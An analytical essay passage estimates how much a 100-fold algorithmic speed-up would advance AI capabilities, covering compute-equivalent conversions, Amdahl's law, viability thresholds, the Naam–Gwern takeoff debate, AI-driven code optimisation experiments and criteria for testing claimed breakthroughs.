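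Hernandez and Brown considered the usual growth-rate analysis impractical for deep learning, because networks find approximate solutions and nobody has a clear measure of how hard a learning problem is. They thought that lower complexity classes mattered earlier, when researchers replaced brute-force search with methods that could work at all. For example, they guessed that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing network, to AlphaGo's level could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. Nobody runs the old method at that size, so measurements rarely capture gains of this kind. The 44-fold figure has the same limitation, because it starts with AlexNet and leaves out any compute AlexNet saved over earlier vision methods.

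## How large a speed-up would make a jump in usefulness, and what would show it

The value to AI of the 2018 commenter's 100-fold speed-up depends on what people do with the computation they save. One way to judge it is to estimate how long developers would need to gain as much by their usual methods.

### Converting speed into capability

Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated makes algorithms almost three times as efficient each year. Together, these increase effective compute, the amount an unchanged method would need to keep up, about 15-fold a year. A single 100-fold gain therefore equals about 1.7 years of ordinary progress (ln 100 ÷ ln 15).

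The Epoch Capabilities Index combines models' results on many tests into a single scale. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so 1.7 years of progress at that rate would add about 24 points. Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 15 points a year would make it 25. GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150, so a 100-fold gain would be roughly as large as the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

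This result depends heavily on the assumptions (arithmetic).

| Assumptions | Years of progress | Index points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compute grows 5-fold a year, algorithms improve 3-fold | 1.7 | 24 |
| Algorithms improve 6-fold | 1.4 | 19 |
| Algorithms don't improve | 2.9 | 40 |
| Algorithms improve 50-fold | 0.8 | 12 |
| Algorithms improve 3-fold, index rises 6 points a year | 1.7 | 10 |

The sixfold figure is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives a range from no improvement to 50-fold. A jump is worth less when ordinary progress is fast, because competitors would catch up sooner. The growth rate of compute matters less. Epoch AI found that compute grew 4.1-fold a year for a broader group of notable models between 2010 and May 2024, and using that rate would change 1.7 years to 1.8.

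The last row uses the rate of improvement of models that don't reason before answering. That rate may be fairer for judging a gain in pretraining alone, because some of the 14 points a year came from training models to reason, and Ho and colleagues left such improvements out of their threefold estimate.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also allows a more direct conversion from compute to capability. It compares models of different sizes within three Llama families, each trained with one recipe. On average, 100 times the compute adds 0.77 units on the paper's scale, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart. That is about three-quarters of the gap between them, or 18 index points. Across the individual families, it ranges from half to nine-tenths of the gap (arithmetic).

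The paper also relates its scale to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take people. A gain of 0.77 units would make the horizon about 17 times longer, so a model that could complete one-hour tasks could then complete tasks of about 17 hours, or two working days. This estimate comes from a good but far from exact fit to models released by 2025.

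A gain of 18 to 24 points could have a large effect on competition. In April 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149 and the leader, GPT-5.5 Pro, scored 162. That gain would have moved DeepSeek from almost a year behind to roughly five to ten months ahead. By comparison, the 7.5% speed-up from faster matrix multiplication would equal about ten days of progress if it applied to a whole training run, and a doubling of efficiency would equal about three months (arithmetic).

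A method with a better growth rate would keep adding to its advantage as compute grew, rather than giving a single jump. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM rose by about 63% a year as compute budgets grew. A new method with a similar advantage over the transformer would make each year's progress about a fifth faster, as long as compute kept growing at its present rate (own calculation).

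### Faster training, cheaper use and longer context

All these conversions assume that developers use the saving to train a better model. A company could instead train the same model with a hundredth of the compute, which would leave capability unchanged but let many more companies afford to train it. According to Epoch AI's trends page, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year. A 100-fold saving would therefore offset 3.7 years of rising costs, or match more than 11 years of gains in chip performance per dollar.

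Training a better model also takes more text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a compute budget 100 times larger calls for ten times as many weights and ten times as much text. A company that already trains on 30 trillion words would need 300 trillion, which it may not be able to find. The larger model would also take ten times as much computation to run, unless the discovery also makes models faster to run. Faster arithmetic would not remove the shortage of text, but an algorithm that learned more from each word could avoid both problems.

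If the speed-up applies only to running a finished model, it doesn't improve any individual answer, but people could use it to let the model reason for longer, make several attempts at each problem or run more copies. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold gain in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored almost 7 index points more than V3, the conventional model it was built from, which is about half a year of progress. Another 100-fold increase in reasoning would probably help less on many tasks, because a model can't always work out knowledge it lacks.

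Longer context helps least on tests with short questions. If attention took no computation, the model of width 12,288 described earlier could process about 15 million tokens with the computation that one million now takes (arithmetic). The gain would be no larger because the model would still have to do the computation for its weight matrices. The usefulness of this gain depends on how many jobs need a text of between one and 15 million tokens, such as a very large code base, and on whether the model can still find the right details in it.

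### The part that stays slow

Amdahl's law gives the overall effect of speeding up one part of a job. If a discovery makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s) times as fast. The next table uses this formula to calculate the overall speed-up from a discovery that makes one part of training 100 times as fast, then converts the result to index points at 24 points per 100-fold gain.

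| Share of the work that becomes 100 times faster | Overall speed-up | Index points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 11 |
| 99% | 50 | 20 |
| 100% | 100 | 24 |

A discovery that eliminates almost all of one half of the work is therefore worth only about three months of progress, so a better method for attention or matrix multiplication is unlikely to cause a jump by itself. A better learning algorithm could cause one, because it would reduce the number of times the model has to do all of the work.

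The same limit applies to a company's research. According to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, final training runs account for a minority of spending on research and development compute. Speeding up only the final runs would leave most of that spending unchanged, but a better learning algorithm would also make many of the experiments cheaper.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, mostly because the company's Claude models wrote it. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, and that human code review has become a new bottleneck. Employees also produce more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

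### Thresholds of viability

Steady progress can produce a sudden change in what people do. Suppose a company would pay $20 to have a contract checked, and the computation costs $100. If that cost falls by a third each year, the check becomes worth buying only in the fourth year. A single 100-fold reduction would do the same at once for every job that now costs less than 100 times its value and that the model can do well enough.

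Usefulness can also jump when reliability passes a threshold. If a job has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the whole job less than 1% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds in 37% of attempts, and at 99.9% in 90%. These calculations assume that errors are independent and the model can't correct them. In this example, an improvement of a few percentage points on a test of single steps would turn a useless product into a useful one.

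Planning software has already gone through a similar change. Ho and colleagues cite a comparison of solvers from about 2001 and 2020 for mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming where some quantities must be whole numbers. Algorithms became 50 times faster and hardware 20 times faster. For 62% of the problems in one recent collection, solving time fell from more than 24 hours to an average of 104 seconds. A dispatcher who needs tomorrow's routes tonight can't use a solver that takes more than 24 hours. A 50-fold gain over 19 years is only about 23% a year, so each user may have experienced a sudden change while the algorithms improved gradually.

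Competition can also magnify small differences. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses chess ratings to estimate that a leading 2016 program would score about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak and win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The essay also suggests that a shipping company with a profit margin of a few per cent could gain a major advantage by removing the last 1% or 2% of inefficiency from its routes.

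These examples suggest that larger speed-ups don't always have larger effects. A 100-fold speed-up that makes no valuable new job feasible could matter less than a threefold one that opens a new market. The commenter's weaker kind of precedent, an advance that makes a field viable, may therefore be as relevant to takeoff as a 100-fold speed-up.

### Naam and Gwern on steep difficulty

The novelist Ramez Naam argued, in posts from about early 2014 quoted by Gwern, that a sudden takeoff is almost impossible because the work required grows steeply with the size of the problem. In computational chemistry, his example, computing power per dollar had risen by a factor of trillions since the 1950s, but simulating molecules was still hard because even the fastest and least accurate methods took work proportional to the square of the problem's size. If designing a mind is equally hard, he wrote, an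 AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. He seems to have reasoned that twice the ability gives only √2 times the result, and √2 is about 70% of 2.

In a second post, Naam presented a reader's chart of how an AI's intelligence would grow under different levels of difficulty. He concluded that almost any difficulty that rises faster than linearly would prevent runaway growth. The chart left out general improvements in hardware.

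In his rebuttal, *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, Hertling (2014) compared the question to Drake's equation for the number of alien civilisations, which multiplies several probabilities that nobody knows precisely.

Gwern argues that an AI's successor need not be worse than the AI, since the AI could copy itself. Gwern adds that proofs of difficulty usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, which people rarely need. For example, the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is intractable in the worst case. But people have solved it exactly for 85,900 cities, and have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest. People can also change the problem, such as by putting barcodes on a warehouse floor so that robots don't have to recognise where they are.

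Gwern also objects that Naam holds resources fixed. If each increase in intelligence takes more computing than the last, an AI could obtain more computing. That is fair, but an AI that needed 100 times more hardware would have to wait for somebody to build it, whereas the commenter's scenario needs only computers that already exist.

A simple model shows what Naam and Gwern each get right. Suppose the total effort needed to reach ability A is A², and a system of ability A supplies effort at a rate proportional to A. A system four times as able works four times as fast, but each further unit of ability takes four times as much effort, so ability rises at a constant pace. If the total effort needed is A³, each further unit takes that system 16 times as much effort, and progress slows to a quarter of its earlier pace. Ability keeps rising without a ceiling in both cases, which fits Gwern's view,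 but it never runs away, which fits Naam's (arithmetic).

The harder question is how to measure ability, because the same models can support either side of the argument depending on the scale. On Epoch's index, every 10 points takes about seven times as much effective compute as the last 10. That is exponential difficulty, the worst case on Naam's chart. Models have still become far more useful, because their inputs also grew exponentially. If ability is measured by time horizon instead, a calculation from the formulas in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* implies that compute has to grow only as the 1.6th power of the horizon, which is less steep than Naam's quadratic case.

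Gwern makes a good case that steep growth rates don't keep AI's effects small. The essay gives much less reason to expect a sudden jump, and some of its best examples, such as accepting approximate answers and adding hardware, allow progress without improving the growth rate. Gwern accepts that showing a serious limit on AI would take a detailed analysis linking algorithms to capability and capability to economic or military results, and a serious forecast of a jump would need the same kind of analysis.

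### Whether AI systems will find such algorithms

Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task of making code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the code up by an average factor of about 3 in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by about 52 in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a factor of 4.

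The published result doesn't show that any growth rate changed, because Anthropic reports only one speed-up for one small training job, without timings at other sizes. A model could reach a 52-fold speed-up by using the chip's matrix units, removing unnecessary copying and combining small operations, all of which would improve the constant factor. The earlier matrix multiplication example gained a factor of 3,000 this way, with the growth rate unchanged. Anthropic could settle the question by timing the original and final code on models of several sizes and texts of several lengths, and checking whether the ratio stays near 52 or keeps rising after the chip is fully busy.

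Anthropic also warns against treating the result as a real-world training speed-up, because the size of the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved. A 52-fold gain in frontier training would equal about a year and a half of progress (arithmetic), but frontier companies start from code that specialists have already tuned. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold on the same task is better evidence about Claude than about how much faster training could become.

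Claude's success shows that AI systems can search well when a computer can score each attempt quickly, as in AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication. A new learning algorithm takes longer to score because someone has to train models of several sizes with it. Testing 1,000 candidates at 10²² FLOP each would take 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 2% of Grok 4's training compute (arithmetic). A leading company could afford that, but each result would take far longer to get than one from code that runs in minutes. AI systems will therefore probably use up many constant-factor gains before they find a much better learning algorithm.

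Another Anthropic experiment gave agents an open research problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two people had spent about a week on it and closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Learning algorithms found by a similar search could easily have the same trouble transferring.

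Automated search might still matter most on neglected problems, where Christiano's argument for gradual progress is weakest. If thousands of agents began to examine algorithms that few people had tried to speed up, several of the jumps the commenter expected could happen within a short period. Those jumps would affect AI progress only if the speed of one of those algorithms was limiting a useful learning method.

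### A test for a claimed breakthrough

The most informative measurement is the compute-equivalent gain at several training budgets spanning at least three or four orders of magnitude. In the invented example below, method A has a constant advantage over the best current transformer, while method B's advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

| The transformer's training compute, FLOP | Gain from method A | Gain from method B |
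| --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹⁶ | 3 | 0.25 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3 | 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 3 | 4 |
| 10²² | 3 | 16 |
| 10²⁴ | 3 | 64 |

A researcher who tests both methods at 10¹⁶ FLOP will keep method A and reject method B, which needs four times as much compute as the transformer at that size. Gundlach and colleagues warn that algorithms like B may exist, and that limits on compute could therefore prevent people from discovering better methods as well as from using them. Testing each method at two budgets would help, but if the budgets are only a factor of 10 apart, a measurement error of a factor of two could entirely hide B's improvement relative to the transformer. Over four orders of magnitude, the same rate of improvement gives a factor of 16, which is much harder to miss.

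A gain that rises up to 10²⁰ FLOP might also level off at 10²², perhaps because there is no more useful text for the new method to train on or because some other part of the model has become the limit. Extrapolating the gain another five orders of magnitude would be a guess, so the claim should cover only the tested range.

A fair comparison also has to meet several other conditions.

| Condition | What to do | What failure would look like |
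| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong baseline | Compare with the best current method and tune both equally at every size | The gain shrinks when somebody tunes the older method |
| Equal quality | Match error on the same text, then test reasoning, recall and long contexts | The new model predicts text well but loses facts or fails at multi-step problems |
| Real running time | Time complete training and use on the same chips, including communication and preparation | The FLOP count falls 100-fold and the time only twofold |
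| Independent replication | Have another team train both models from published instructions | The other team gets a much smaller gain, or the training is unstable |

Tuning is probably the hardest condition to meet. Poor settings can exaggerate a new method's advantage by weakening the baseline, as they long did for SGD, or hide a real advantage, as the usual learning rates did for structured matrices. Trying every setting at the largest size is too expensive, so a team has to estimate good settings from smaller runs and then check a few.

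The running-time test can distinguish a failed algorithm from one that lacks suitable software, as the Fourier transform did before FlashFFTConv. If the FLOP saving grows with size but the running time doesn't improve, a better kernel may be worth writing before giving up on the algorithm. If the FLOP saving shrinks with size, faster code won't restore the advantage.

A speed-up that fails the growth test can still be useful to a developer. A constant threefold gain equals about five months of progress at the 15-fold annual rate (arithmetic), but it falls well short of the 100-fold jump that the commenter's stronger test requires.

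A company might keep such an algorithm secret, so outsiders would have to look for its effects. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no new record on Epoch's index beat the previous one by more than 7 points. A jump of 18 to 24 points would therefore be unmistakable, unless the company released weaker versions first. A change in the pace of progress is harder to detect. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38% of the cases where none had occurred. A jump in scores also wouldn't show what caused it, since more compute, better data or longer reasoning could produce one too.
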